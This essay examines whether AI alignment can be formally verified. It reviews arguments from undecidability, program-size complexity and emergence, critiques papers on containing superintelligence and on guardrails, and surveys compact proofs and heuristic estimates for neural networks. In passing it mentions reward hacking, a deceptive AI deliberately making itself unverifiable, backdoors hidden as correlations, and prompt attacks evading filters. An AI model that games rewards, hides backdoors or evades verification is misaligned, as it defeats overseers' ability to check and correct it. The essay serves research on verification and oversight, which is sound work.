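Knowing the equations and the initial conditions may not be enough to predict what a system will do. *The Theory of Everything* (Laughlin and Pines, 2000) points out that physicists have long had an equation for ordinary matter, the Schrödinger equation for electrons and atomic nuclei. In principle it covers air, steel and people, but nobody can solve it accurately for more than about ten particles, because if describing one particle takes N numbers, describing k particles takes Nᵏ. If N is 100, describing ten particles takes 10²⁰ numbers. Biologists therefore can't find out what a protein does by solving the equation for its atoms.

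Philip Anderson argued in *More Is Different* (1972) that even if we can reduce everything to simple laws, we can't necessarily rebuild the world from them, because new regularities appear at each scale. The ammonia molecule is a pyramid that turns inside out tens of billions of times a second, so it has no lasting orientation. A sugar molecule could in principle do the same, but it is so much bigger that it practically never does, so it stays left-handed or right-handed. Chemists need handedness to describe sugar, although the equations for its parts treat left and right alike. A neural network's parts are additions, multiplications and a few other simple operations. If Anderson's argument also applies to networks, a proof of alignment would need concepts such as "goal" or "deception" that don't appear at the level of these operations, and we would have to define them in terms of the network's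 parameters.

Some questions about matter have no general method of solution. Many materials need a minimum amount of energy to leave their lowest-energy state, and physicists call this minimum the spectral gap. *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf, 2015) proves that no algorithm can always determine from the interactions between particles whether an infinite flat lattice has a gap, even if each particle interacts only with its neighbours. The proof uses interactions whose lowest-energy state encodes the run of a computer program, so that the gap depends on whether the program ever stops. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no algorithm can always determine whether a program stops.

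The rule for the particles can be short, then, even though no general method can determine whether a gap exists. But the proof requires an infinite lattice and concerns the whole class of materials. Physicists have still proved that some particular models have a gap.

Stephen Wolfram found a simpler example of a short law with complicated results, which you can try on squared paper. The top row has one black square and the rest are white. The colour of each square in the rows below depends on the square directly above it and that square's left and right neighbours. If the left neighbour is white, the new square is black when at least one of the other two is black. If the left neighbour is black, the new square is black only when the other two are both white. This procedure, which Wolfram calls Rule 30, produces a pattern so irregular that he used its middle column to generate random numbers.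 He conjectures that the only way to predict that column is to work through the rows, a property he calls computational irreducibility.

*Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025) applies the idea to AI. The paper argues that AI systems are unpredictable and irreducible, so any sufficiently advanced one will explore behaviour outside predictable constraints, and perfect alignment is unattainable. Rule 30 shows that the conclusion doesn't follow from irreducibility alone:

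1. The first square to the left of the pattern has white, white and black above it, so it turns black.
2. The first square to the right has black, white and white above it, so it turns black too.
3. Every square further out has three white squares above it, so it stays white.

The pattern therefore grows by exactly one square on each side in every row, forever. We can prove this without predicting anything about the squares inside the pattern.

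### Short laws that hold for complex systems

Physics has many limits of this kind. In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual-motion machines. If every part of a machine conserves energy, so does the whole machine, however many wheels and weights the inventor adds, and the examiner doesn't need to study the drawings. Energy conservation is an invariant, like the temperature band in the thermostat proof. Emmy Noether proved in 1918 that conservation laws of this type follow from symmetries, and energy conservation follows from the fact that the laws of physics don't change over time.

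These limits apply to AI systems as well. A robot with a 100-watt-hour battery and no other source of energy cannot lift a one-tonne load more than about 37 metres, however intelligent its software is.

Thermodynamics is short for a different reason. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and nobody could follow them all. Yet the pressure they exert is steady, because it is an average over a huge number of collisions. Such an average typically fluctuates by a fraction of about one divided by the square root of the number of molecules, which here is less than one part in a hundred billion.

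Laughlin and Pines point to exact results that hold even in messy materials. In the quantum Hall effect, the electrical resistance of a thin layer of electrons in a strong magnetic field takes certain values with extraordinary precision, even though real samples contain impurities. A general organising principle fixes those values, so the details of the sample hardly matter. Laughlin and Pines stress how little we can learn from the fundamental equation, but these exact results are also one of the best reasons to hope for short laws at a higher level.

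Averaging is unlikely to give alignment a law like these. One unusually fast molecule makes no difference to a pressure gauge, but one answer that helps someone make a weapon could be a disaster. Attackers also search for such exceptions, while in a gas they arise by chance. An invariant strong enough to imply good behaviour would be more useful. In physics, symmetry supplies invariants, but nobody has found one for honesty or good intentions in a trained network, and ordinary training gives no guarantee that one exists.

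### What Chaitin's theorem rules out

The idea that complexity defeats proof also has an exact form in mathematical logic. It uses program-size complexity, also called Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity H(s) of a string of symbols s is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints s and then stops. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print "0" a million times. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand strings of n bits can be shortened by more than ten bits. According to Aaronson's *In Defense of Kolmogorov Complexity*, researchers have used the same measure as a language for thermodynamics since the 1980s.

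Chaitin (1974), in *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems*, used this approach to study how hard theorems are to prove. His best-known result concerns any theory that has a finite description, is strong enough for arithmetic and proves only true statements. For each such theory there is a number c for which the theory can't prove "H(s) > c" about any particular string, even though this is true of all but finitely many strings. The proof goes roughly as follows:

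1. Suppose the theory proves "H(s) > 1,000,000" for some string s.
2. Write a program that goes through every possible proof in order, stops at the first one that proves a statement of this form, and prints the string it is about.
3. This program has to contain the axioms, the rules for checking proofs and the number 1,000,000. Say that it takes 50,000 bits.
4. A 50,000-bit program has then printed a string that, according to the theory, no program of a million bits or fewer can print.

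The theory proves only true statements, so this can't happen, and the search in step 2 never ends. The argument is related to an old paradox about "the smallest number that nobody can name in fewer than a billion words". That phrase itself names the number in far fewer than a billion words.

Chaitin drew a wider conclusion from it, that a twenty-pound theorem cannot be derived from ten pounds of axioms. This principle would give sceptics about alignment a powerful argument, because a theorem about 175 GB of parameters is very heavy and any axioms we could write down are light, but it is false if weight means program-size complexity. If n is a random number with a million digits, the statement n + 1 = 1 + n is far more complex than the axioms of arithmetic, yet its proof is trivial. *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability* (Salehi, 2023) recounts that Chaitin gave this example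 himself and retreated to a narrower claim.

In 2005, Calude and Jürgensen, in *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?*, tried to rescue the principle by changing the measure. They subtract the length of a statement from its program-size complexity:

δ(x) = H(x) − |x|.

The million-digit example is no longer a problem, because the statement's length grows with its complexity. Calude and Jürgensen then argue that every theory of the kind Chaitin considered has a limit N such that it proves no statement x with δ(x) > N. The main step is the simple observation that a program can always print a theorem by containing it word for word, plus a fixed number of bits of instructions. So H(x) is at most |x| + d for some constant d, and δ(x) is at most d.

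But this step works for false statements as well as true ones. Grenet (2009), in *Acceptable Complexity Measures of Theorems*, corrects a mistake in the definition and accepts the theorem, but notes that the bound holds for every grammatical formula. Salehi objects that some provable statements are above the limit. He takes a statement S well above the limit and forms "if a contradiction is true, then S". Any theory can prove this, since everything follows from a contradiction. The extra words change the length and the complexity by only a small fixed amount, so the new statement is also above the limit.

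These two observations largely defeat the rescue. If some statements exceed the limit, Salehi's method turns them into provable statements that exceed it too, and the theorem is false. If no statement exceeds it, as Grenet's remark implies, the theorem is true but doesn't rule out any proof. Salehi constructs other measures that satisfy Chaitin's principle, but one of them gives weight 0 to every theory true in some chosen mathematical structure and weight 1 to all others, so it doesn't measure complexity in the ordinary sense.

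Even the constant c in Chaitin's original theorem is a poor guide to what a theory can prove. Raatikainen's *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem* (1998) shows that the constant depends on how we number computer programs, and that for any given theory we can choose a numbering that makes it zero.

Chaitin's theorem does limit proofs that a particular object is complex, and for alignment this limit is a problem for the sceptic. GPT-3's parameters take up 1.4 trillion bits at one byte each, and a sceptic might want to prove that no much shorter description of them exists. The theorem makes such a statement unprovable if the minimum length it claims is above the constant c. Researchers may fail for decades to find a short description and still be unable to prove that there isn't one.

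### A one-line proof about a program of any size

Let f be any program that takes an input and returns a number. It may have 175 billion parameters or a thousand times as many. Add one last step that clips the result:

y = min(1, max(0, f(x))).

The inner part is never below 0, and y is the smaller of that and 1, so y always lies between 0 and 1.

The proof doesn't depend on anything inside f, so the theorem holds for every f and doesn't have to include the 175 GB of parameters. This makes it much shorter than a theorem about one particular network. The proof also doesn't have to check each of the 10⁹⁶²⁸ possible inputs. However, some computations return a special value that means "not a number", which the clipping step has to catch. The proof also doesn't cover anything f does besides returning its result, such as sending a message over a network connection.

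A complex object can therefore have simple, provable properties, and some of them are useful. A payment system can refuse any transfer that would take an AI agent's spending above £1,000 that day, and we can prove the limit holds without knowing how the agent thinks. Großmann, who denies that anyone can guarantee alignment in open-ended settings, accepts that people can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. He mentions restricting an agent to approved actions as a target people can state explicitly.

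The open question is whether alignment is a property of this kind. A final step can easily enforce a limit on the form of an output, but harm often depends on what other people can do with that output. Großmann imagines a model that has to build a secure chat application and must not attack any software. It finds an unknown flaw in a widely used cryptographic library and avoids the affected function with an unusual workaround. The model never exploits the flaw, but an expert who reads the code may work out from the workaround where the flaw is. A filter that blocked attack code would let this through. To stop it, the filter would have to account for the library, the workaround and what the expert could infer. Such a filter might need to be another large network, and we would then have to prove something about that network instead.

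We could also clip more severely. A system that always returns 0.5 is very easy to verify but useless. Any limit short of that rules out some harm and probably some useful work. Limits on a thermostat or on payments sacrifice little useful work. Nobody knows how much useful work a general assistant could still do under limits strict enough to exclude serious harm.

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*, explains more specifically how complexity hinders alignment, identifying barriers that depend on the number of tasks, agents and possible states. He finds that when the range of tasks is large and the samples are finite, a system is bound to engage in reward hacking somewhere, meaning that it scores well on the measured goal in a way the designers didn't want. This happens because samples rarely include the unusual states where mistakes do the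 most harm. He advises concentrating oversight on safety-critical behaviour instead of spreading it evenly. Short proofs of narrow limits fit that advice well.

The choice of system matters too, because developers could choose one that is easier to prove things about. *Alignment Might Never Be Solved, By Humans or AI* argues that messy networks may remain hard to align even for AI systems that want to pass on their own goals to a successor. Readers replied that developers should avoid building messy models, and that sparser networks, which have fewer connections, would be easier to verify. The essay's author answered that using only systems people can interpret might always put developers at some disadvantage to those who don't accept that limit.

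## The case that verification is impossible in principle

Some sceptics argue that nobody could verify AI systems even with unlimited time and memory, because there is a limit to what any program can determine about other programs. Alan Turing discovered this limit in 1936, and Henry Gordon Rice showed in 1953 that it applies to almost every question about what programs do. Nobody disputes these theorems, but people disagree about whether they matter to a developer who wants to verify one particular AI system.

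### Why no program can check all the others

Some programs finish and others run forever. Telling them apart is called the halting problem. Suppose somebody has written a program called Halts, which takes any program and any input and always returns the right answer. We could then write a program called Contrary:

1. Take the text of a program as input.
2. Use Halts to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input.
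3. If the answer is yes, run forever. If the answer is no, stop.

When Contrary runs on its own text, it runs forever if Halts returns "yes" and stops if Halts returns "no". Halts is wrong in both cases, so no program can solve the halting problem for every program and input.

Rice's theorem applies to questions about a program's behaviour, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. It covers whether a program ever prints the letter X, but not whether its code is longer than a thousand lines. Rice proved that any question about behaviour is undecidable unless the answer is the same for every program. A question is undecidable if no algorithm can answer it correctly for every program.

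Take the question whether a program ever produces a harmful output, and assume that people have agreed exactly which outputs are harmful. Suppose that a program called Checker always answers this question correctly. To find out whether some program T stops on an input I, we write a new program with two steps:

1. Run T on I and throw away the result.
2. Print a harmful output.

The new program prints the harmful output if T stops and prints nothing if T runs forever, so we could use Checker's answer about the new program to determine whether T stops. This would work for any T and any I, so Checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

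The same argument works for any other behaviour that a program running forever in silence lacks, if we replace step 2 with a program that has that behaviour. A silent program does have some behaviours, such as never printing anything harmful. For those, we ask whether a program lacks the behaviour instead of whether it has it, since a correct answer to one question gives the answer to the other.

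Checker would have been useful to mathematicians. Suppose T searches for positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n greater than 2, for which aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, and stops if it finds any. Pierre de Fermat claimed in the 1630s that no such numbers exist, but nobody proved it until Andrew Wiles in 1994. With Checker, anyone could have settled the question by adding the harmful second step to this T and running Checker on the result.

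### Deciding whether a program will cause harm

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, a peer-reviewed paper by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), uses this two-step program to argue that nobody can guarantee control of an AI far more intelligent than people. It considers a hypothetical algorithm that decides, for any program and any input, whether running the program on that input will harm humans. Such an algorithm would solve the halting problem, so it can't exist. The result rules out only an algorithm that is right for every program and every input.

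To apply it to a superintelligence, they assume that such a machine could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. Under their strict definition of containment, a control strategy has to stop the machine whenever it would do harm and let it act whenever it wouldn't. Keeping the machine switched off would be safe, but it wouldn't count as containment because it would also block harmless actions.

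Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that approximate methods could in principle make the error rate as small as we like, though never zero. Yampolskiy, who shares their pessimism, points out in *On Controllability of AI* that they prove the result "only for arbitrary programs".

The usual reply starts from that restriction. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, points out that engineers want to know about particular programs. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is easy to predict. Likewise, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. A harder case is the program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and would do harm only after finding one. Wiles's proof shows that the search never stops, so the program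 is harmless.

Alfonseca and colleagues give an example that now supports this reply. A busy beaver is the simple machine, among those with a given number of internal states, that writes the most symbols before it stops. No algorithm can identify busy beavers for every number of states. When the paper appeared, about 40 five-state machines seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved that they did. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case. Its proof classifies about 181 million machines and was verified with the proof checker Coq.

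Those who argue that verification is impossible are right, however, that such successes never produce a general method. For each number of states, some algorithm gives the right answers, but the algorithms must become more complex without limit as the number of states rises. Similarly, researchers who verify one AI system may need new ideas for the next one.

Alfonseca and colleagues also anticipate the objection that formal verification already works. They answer that it works only for restricted programs and inputs, and that a machine that helps with epidemics or poverty can't be restricted this way. CSER replies that engineers could build a very capable AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, since the problems people want to solve aren't arbitrary.

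Even a machine that runs arbitrary programs can have provable properties. The JavaScript engine in *SafeJIT* can run any script, and JavaScript can express any algorithm, yet the engine provably never crashes. The proof shows that the engine handles every possible instruction safely, so it doesn't need to predict what each script will do. Proving that nobody comes to harm would be much harder, but a machine's ability to run every program doesn't rule it out.

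*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026), also peer-reviewed, argues from the halting problem that misalignment is inevitable in sufficiently general AI systems. The same example counts against this argument. Undecidability limits what one algorithm can determine about a whole class of systems, but it doesn't make any particular system in the class misaligned.

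### What a time limit changes

Alfonseca and colleagues add that, by Rice's theorem, we may be unable to tell whether a machine is superintelligent. In the preprint *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) objects that the theorem covers only what a program computes, not how it does so. If ChatGPT took a year to answer each question, people would probably think it less intelligent, even though its answers would be the same. If intelligence depends partly on speed, as this suggests, Rice's theorem doesn't settle whether we can recognise it. This objection doesn't affect the proof about harm, because that proof relies directly on the halting problem.

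Whether a program produces a harmful output becomes decidable if we set a time limit. In its first million steps, for example, a program can read at most a million symbols of its input, so there are finitely many cases. We could in principle run them all, although there would be far too many to run in practice.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues base a proposal for safer AI on such limits in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024). *Scientific Reports* published a peer-reviewed version of their paper as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). They study inner alignment, which is whether a model actually pursues the goal its developers specified. They assume that the specification is a program, called the judge, that approves or rejects any pair of input and output. A model is aligned if the judge approves its output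 for every input. They prove that no verifier can correctly decide, for every possible model, whether that model is aligned.

Their informal argument resembles the one about Contrary. Given any verifier, we can write a model that runs a copy of the verifier on the model's own code. If the verifier returns "aligned", the model gives an output the judge rejects. Otherwise, it gives one the judge approves.

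A sound verifier that may return "can't tell" loses little under this argument. It can't return "aligned" for this model, because that would make the model misbehave and the verdict false. So it returns "can't tell", the model behaves well, and the verifier has failed to certify a harmless system. A sound verifier must therefore be incomplete, but nothing in the argument requires it to approve a dangerous system. Incompleteness matters to a developer only if the verifier also fails on the system the developer wants to use.

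Real computers have finite memory, so questions about them are decidable in principle. Melo and colleagues reply that checking one computer would take a much larger computer, which would need checking by one larger still. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to list every state of a machine, but less serious for someone who has a proof, because the proof checker can stay small enough for people to inspect.

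### Building from parts that already have proofs

Melo and colleagues don't conclude that provably aligned AI is impossible. They recommend building it from parts that already have the required property, using only operations that preserve it. For example, a layer of an ordinary neural network always halts because it performs a fixed number of simple steps, such as additions and multiplications, and a stack of such layers always halts too. If the input has L bits, there are 2ᴸ possible inputs, and a verifier could in principle run the judge on the network's output for each one.

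Loops can break this guarantee. A language model produces text one token at a time until it generates an end marker, which it might never do, so developers cap the number of tokens. If they then turn the model into an agent by running it repeatedly on its own output, the agent may never stop, even though each run does. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps. They would also keep the number of final states small, perhaps about 32, so that human specialists could examine each one. They emphasise that a system that always halts isn't necessarily aligned, since halting only makes the question of its alignment decidable.

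For a system that always halts, the paper also describes a way to avoid verifying the network. A judge examines each output before it is released, and the system replaces any rejected output with a harmless default answer. Everything the system releases therefore satisfies the judge by construction. But somebody has to write the judge first, which is the specification problem again. A judge that examines one output at a time could also approve every step of a harmful plan.

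This advice is sound, and it agrees with Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to build systems with proof in mind, but it is much easier to follow for halting than for alignment. Engineers know many components that always halt, and many ways to combine them. Nobody has supplied a similar set of aligned components, or shown which ways of combining them keep the whole system aligned.

### Finite sets of guardrails

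AI companies also use guardrails, which are rules and filters that block unacceptable requests or answers. In the preprint *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), Apostol Vassilev of the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) argues that no finite set of guardrails can block every prompt that a company's policy forbids. He argues that for any policy and any proof-checking program, some truth about a forbidden prompt has no proof that the program accepts. He first considers prompts of unlimited length, then those that fit into a real model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once.

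Vassilev's proof adapts Chaitin's argument about program-size complexity. The true statement it shows to be unprovable has the form "every program that prints this prompt is longer than n bits". That statement is about how far the prompt can be compressed, not whether it is harmful or whether a filter would stop it. A company that accepts only a hundred approved questions and blocks everything else lets no forbidden prompt through, even though its checker still can't prove which prompts are incompressible. So Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow from his theorem.

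The version of the theorem for real context windows is supposed to give a true statement that has no accepted proof, but in one of the proof's two cases the statement about program length is false. Vassilev treats the lack of an accepted proof for this false statement as enough. A limit on length also makes the number of prompts finite, so a complete list of the forbidden ones exists in principle, even if nobody could ever store it.

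He may still be right about filters in practice. People can phrase the same request in a huge number of ways, so a filter with a modest number of rules will probably miss some. He cites tests in which prompt attacks succeeded against AI agents almost every time, and advises companies to keep looking for new attacks and updating their rules. That is good advice, but it rests on experience with current systems rather than a theorem about all possible ones.

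### Agarwal's two barriers

Agarwal's *No Certificate for Alignment*, another preprint, allows for imperfect verifiers. Besides soundness and completeness, it considers tractability, meaning that a verifier's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Its central claim is that if alignment requires good behaviour on every possible input, a verifier can have any two of these properties for all the models in a broad class, but not all three. This trilemma is more relevant to engineers than plain undecidability, because they need an answer within a reasonable time.

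One of the two barriers that the trilemma combines is computational. For AI systems that can carry out any computation, Agarwal uses Rice's theorem to show that no exact verifier exists, however long it runs. Agarwal notes that this result doesn't apply to deployed language models, because they have fixed context windows and finite numerical precision. For those models, the argument relies on a separate result about how hard it is to check neural networks, which limits how fast a verifier can be in the worst case but doesn't rule one out. An agent that saves notes to a disk and reads them back is closer to a system that can carry out any computation, but its disk is finite, so the result from Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it either.

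The other barrier concerns information. Agarwal illustrates it with a classifier that takes a number x between 0 and 1 and returns 1 if x is greater than a fixed number θ, and 0 otherwise. The classifier counts as aligned if it returns 1 on at least 95 per cent of inputs, so θ must be at most 0.05. A classifier with θ = 0.04 is therefore aligned and one with θ = 0.06 isn't, but their answers differ only when x is above 0.04 and at most 0.06. A verifier that tests 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 gets the same answers from both. If the verifier is sound, meaning that it never approves a misaligned classifier, it has to reject both, including the aligned one.

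A better query removes most of the difficulty. If the verifier tries x = 0.05 and gets 1, then θ is below 0.05 and the classifier is aligned. If it gets 0, then θ is 0.05 or more. Only the case where θ is exactly 0.05 remains in doubt, and no finite number of queries can settle it, because θ might be slightly above 0.05 and still below the next number the verifier tries. Agarwal obtains a wider range of errors by moving the boundary between aligned and misaligned after the verifier has fixed its n queries. The verifier then wrongly rejects aligned classifiers across a range of θ at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide.

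That version is closer to the position of somebody who tests a large language model without knowing where the dangerous inputs are.

But a verifier that can read θ doesn't need any queries. It gets the right answer immediately by comparing θ with 0.05, so it is sound, complete and tractable for this example. Agarwal's definition of a verifier allows this, because the verifier takes the system itself as input. The proof of the second barrier, however, assumes that the verifier learns about the system only from its answers to queries. The paper's own examples of sound tools read the network's weights, which correspond to θ.

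The second barrier, missing information, doesn't apply to a verifier that can read the weights, because the weights and the code together determine what the network returns for every input. The verifier may still need an impossibly long calculation to work out what the weights imply, but that is the computational barrier. Agarwal's claim that the information barrier would remain even if the computational one disappeared is therefore true only for a verifier limited to asking the network questions.

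An experiment in the same paper shows the difference. Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units, aiming for an output of at least 0.5 throughout a square region. A sound tool then calculated a range that must contain each layer's values. It certified at most 49 per cent of the region. The paper presents this as confirmation of the second barrier, but the tool reads the weights, so it can't have failed for lack of queries. The ranges may have been too wide, or the network may have fallen below 0.5 somewhere, since it was only 95 per cent accurate on a grid of test points.

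An exact check would be easy for a network this small. Each hidden unit switches on or off along a straight line, and 32 lines cut a plane into at most 529 pieces. Within each piece the output changes at a constant rate, so its lowest value is at a corner, and a computer could quickly check all the corners.

### Choosing a system that can have a proof

We can prove things about particular programs, but we can't always prove that a harmless program is harmless. A program could work through every consequence of the standard axioms of mathematics, looking for a contradiction, and do something harmful if it found one. Almost all mathematicians believe it would never find one. But Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that consistent axioms of this strength can't prove their own consistency. So if the program is harmless, those axioms can't prove that it is. A stronger set of axioms could, but we could then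 write a similar program for that set.

This program is the best support for Yampolskiy's view that verification can be impossible even for a safe system. But it needs a machine with unlimited memory, because its search would eventually run out of space on a finite one. It is also very unusual. CSER observes that writing a program that is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. A deceptive AI might make that effort, but a sound verifier would not certify the result.

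Because no universal verifier exists, developers can't train whatever system they like and count on verifying its alignment later, and regulators can't require such a verifier. Developers who want a proof have to design the system for it, for example by limiting how long it runs and which actions it can take. They also have to accept that a sound verifier will reject some safe designs. Today's language models are particular programs with finite memory, so undecidability doesn't rule out a proof about any one of them, but their developers didn't design them with such a proof in mind.

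## How long a proof about a neural network has to be

One way to prove something about a network is to run it on every possible input, which is exact but feasible only when the inputs are short. A network that reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 has 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, and a computer can run the network on all of them. A network that reads ten such numbers has more than a billion billion possible inputs.

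At the other extreme, a verifier can use the weights to calculate a range that must contain each unit's value, one layer at a time. This requires no understanding of what the network is doing and little more computation than running it once, but the ranges are often too wide to be useful. Suppose the input x lies between 0 and 1, two hidden units both copy x, and the output is the first unit minus the second. The output is always 0. But the verifier tracks only the range of each unit, not the fact that the two are equal, so it calculates that the output lies between −1 and 1. Over many layers, such overestimates can widen the range until it excludes nothing.

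Someone who notices that the two units are copies can prove in one line that the output is 0. Understanding a network might therefore make a proof both short and precise. Researchers have tested this on small networks.

### A network that finds the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to pick out the largest of K numbers. Most of their work used K = 4, the longest input for which they could run every case. Each network had one layer and about 8,300 parameters. They trained 151 of them from different random starting points, and average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

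The researchers then worked out how the networks did it. A transformer uses a step called attention to set how much each input item contributes to the answer. These networks give each number about 3.4 times the weight of a number one smaller, so a 40 gets about 12 times the weight of a 38. They then copy the most heavily weighted number to the output. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in roughly one input in 8,000.

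From this account they wrote 102 proof strategies. Each strategy is a calculation on the weights, together with a proof that, for any network of this design, the result is never higher than the network's true accuracy. The calculation makes up nearly all of the proof, so they measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations:

| Proof | Approximate operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
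|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| "Cubic" proof, which uses part of the explanation | 34 million | 95.3% |
| "Sub-cubic" proof, which uses all of it | 2 million | 70.2% |

The cubic proof checks only inputs that contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Gross and colleagues proved that if a network is right on every such input formed from a given input, it is right on the given input too. This reduces the number of cases from 64⁴ to around 64³ and makes the proof about four million times shorter.

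The sub-cubic proofs are shorter still because they don't check every combination of three numbers. They check pairs and then combine the worst results, but combining them carelessly can give a very poor bound.

### A small bound worked by hand

Let the margin be the score of the right answer minus the score of a wrong one, so that the network prefers the right answer whenever the margin is positive. Suppose that the margin is f(x, y) + g(y, z), where x, y and z can each be 1 or 2, and that the two parts take these values:

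| | f, depending on x | g, depending on z |
|---|---|---|
| y = 1 | 10 or 11 | −8 or −6 |
| y = 2 | 2 or 3 | 0 or 2 |

The smallest margin is 10 − 8 = 2 in the top row and 2 + 0 = 2 in the bottom row, so the network always scores the right answer highest. But this calculation covers x, y and z together. If each had 64 possible values, there would be 262,144 combinations, while a table for f or g alone would have 4,096 entries.

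The cheap method adds the smallest f anywhere in the table to the smallest g, which gives 2 − 8 = −6. That bound is true but useless, because it takes f from the row where y is 2 and g from the row where y is 1. We can do better by noticing that g depends mainly on y:

1. The average of g is −7 when y = 1, and 1 when y = 2.
2. Adding these averages to f gives 3 or 4 in both rows, so the smallest value is 3.
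3. The true g is never more than 1 below its average.
4. The margin is therefore at least 3 − 1 = 2.

This still needs only the two small tables, and here the bound happens to be exact. Gross and colleagues call this method the "mean+diff trick". Without it, the accuracy their sub-cubic proof could guarantee fell from 70 to 35 per cent, although the proof was about as long.

Among the 151 networks, those that fitted the simplified explanation more closely tended to get better guarantees from proofs of the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations of networks, since a good explanation should lead to a short proof and a tight bound.

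### Errors with no pattern

The researchers' main obstacle to shortening the proofs further was accounting for how approximation errors combine. The networks calculate attention by multiplying several matrices, which are tables of parameters. One pattern in the product is about 600 times as strong as the next, so keeping only that pattern causes a small error. Simplifying each matrix before multiplying would take less computation, but the proof must then allow for the worst way in which the separate errors could combine. The resulting error bound is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which makes the guarantee trivial.

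To see why, suppose we add a million errors, each of which is +1 or −1. If the signs are unrelated, the total will typically be about 1,000 above or below zero. A proof that uses only the size of each error has to allow for a total of 1,000,000. To prove a tighter bound, we must show that the errors partly cancel, which may require examining every sign.

Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short explanation a person could follow of why such errors don't build up from layer to layer. Their networks had a single attention layer and no MLP blocks, the other main component of a language model. A large model has many layers of both.

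### Estimates in place of guarantees

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that helped fund this work, concluded that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* explains that this is because a lack of structure is hard to prove. For example, mathematicians believe that one in ten of the decimal digits of π is a 0, but nobody has proved it. A proof would have to rule out every hidden pattern that could make zeros more or less common.

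ARC wants to use heuristic arguments instead, which treat quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) proposes this rule as the basis for such reasoning. The estimate of one in ten follows immediately if we presume that the digits of π behave like random ones. Similarly, presuming that the million errors are unrelated gives a typical total of 1,000 without examining them. A heuristic argument can be shorter than a proof because it has to describe only the structure that exists.

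ARC measures how much such an argument explains by counting the coincidences that remain. Its example is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs that always outputs "true". With no explanation, each of the 256 possible inputs is a separate coincidence, for a total of 256 bits of surprise. The circuit ends in an OR gate, which outputs "true" for three-quarters of random inputs, and noticing this lowers the total to about 107 bits. One half of the circuit also always computes the opposite of the other half, so one of them must be true. Describing that pattern takes 23 bits and leaves nothing to explain. This full explanation is a proof, while the one about the OR gate is only a reason to expect "true" more often.

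The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives up soundness. *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which a catastrophe happens only if three conditions hold together, each with a probability of one in a million. If they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. An estimator that uses this independence needs about three million samples, while waiting for a catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸. But if the conditions always occur together, the real probability is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher than the estimate. Someone who planted a backdoor in a network would be creating and hiding such a correlation. ARC hopes to deal with this by building up the explanation while the network trains, so that it can take account of how training shaped the network.

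ARC also wrote a heuristic version of the cubic proof for the network that finds the largest number. Its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were. That makes them useful for prediction, but they can be too high, whereas a proven bound is meant to be cautious.

### Failures too rare to see in tests

Heuristic arguments would be most valuable for failures that tests are unlikely to find. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains that a tester who tries n random inputs will almost never see an output much rarer than one in n, and so can't tell whether its probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. In the first experiments, the method inspired by ARC's ideas did worse than the baseline.

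Other methods still use sampling, but in stages. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ and breaks the rare event into a chain of likelier ones. For instance, an event with a probability of 10⁻⁸ could be the last of eight steps, each with a one-in-ten chance of following the one before. This makes estimates practical in a range where ordinary sampling would need too many samples. But the event it studies, a model's top choice for the next token being one particular token, is far easier to define than harmful behaviour.

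In 2025 ARC adopted the more specific goal of estimating a network's average output from its weights at least as accurately as sampling could with the same computation. It conjectures that every network has an explanation that makes this possible and is no larger than a fixed multiple of the network's size. An algorithm would read these explanations, which ARC expects could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. They would still be short compared with a list of all inputs.

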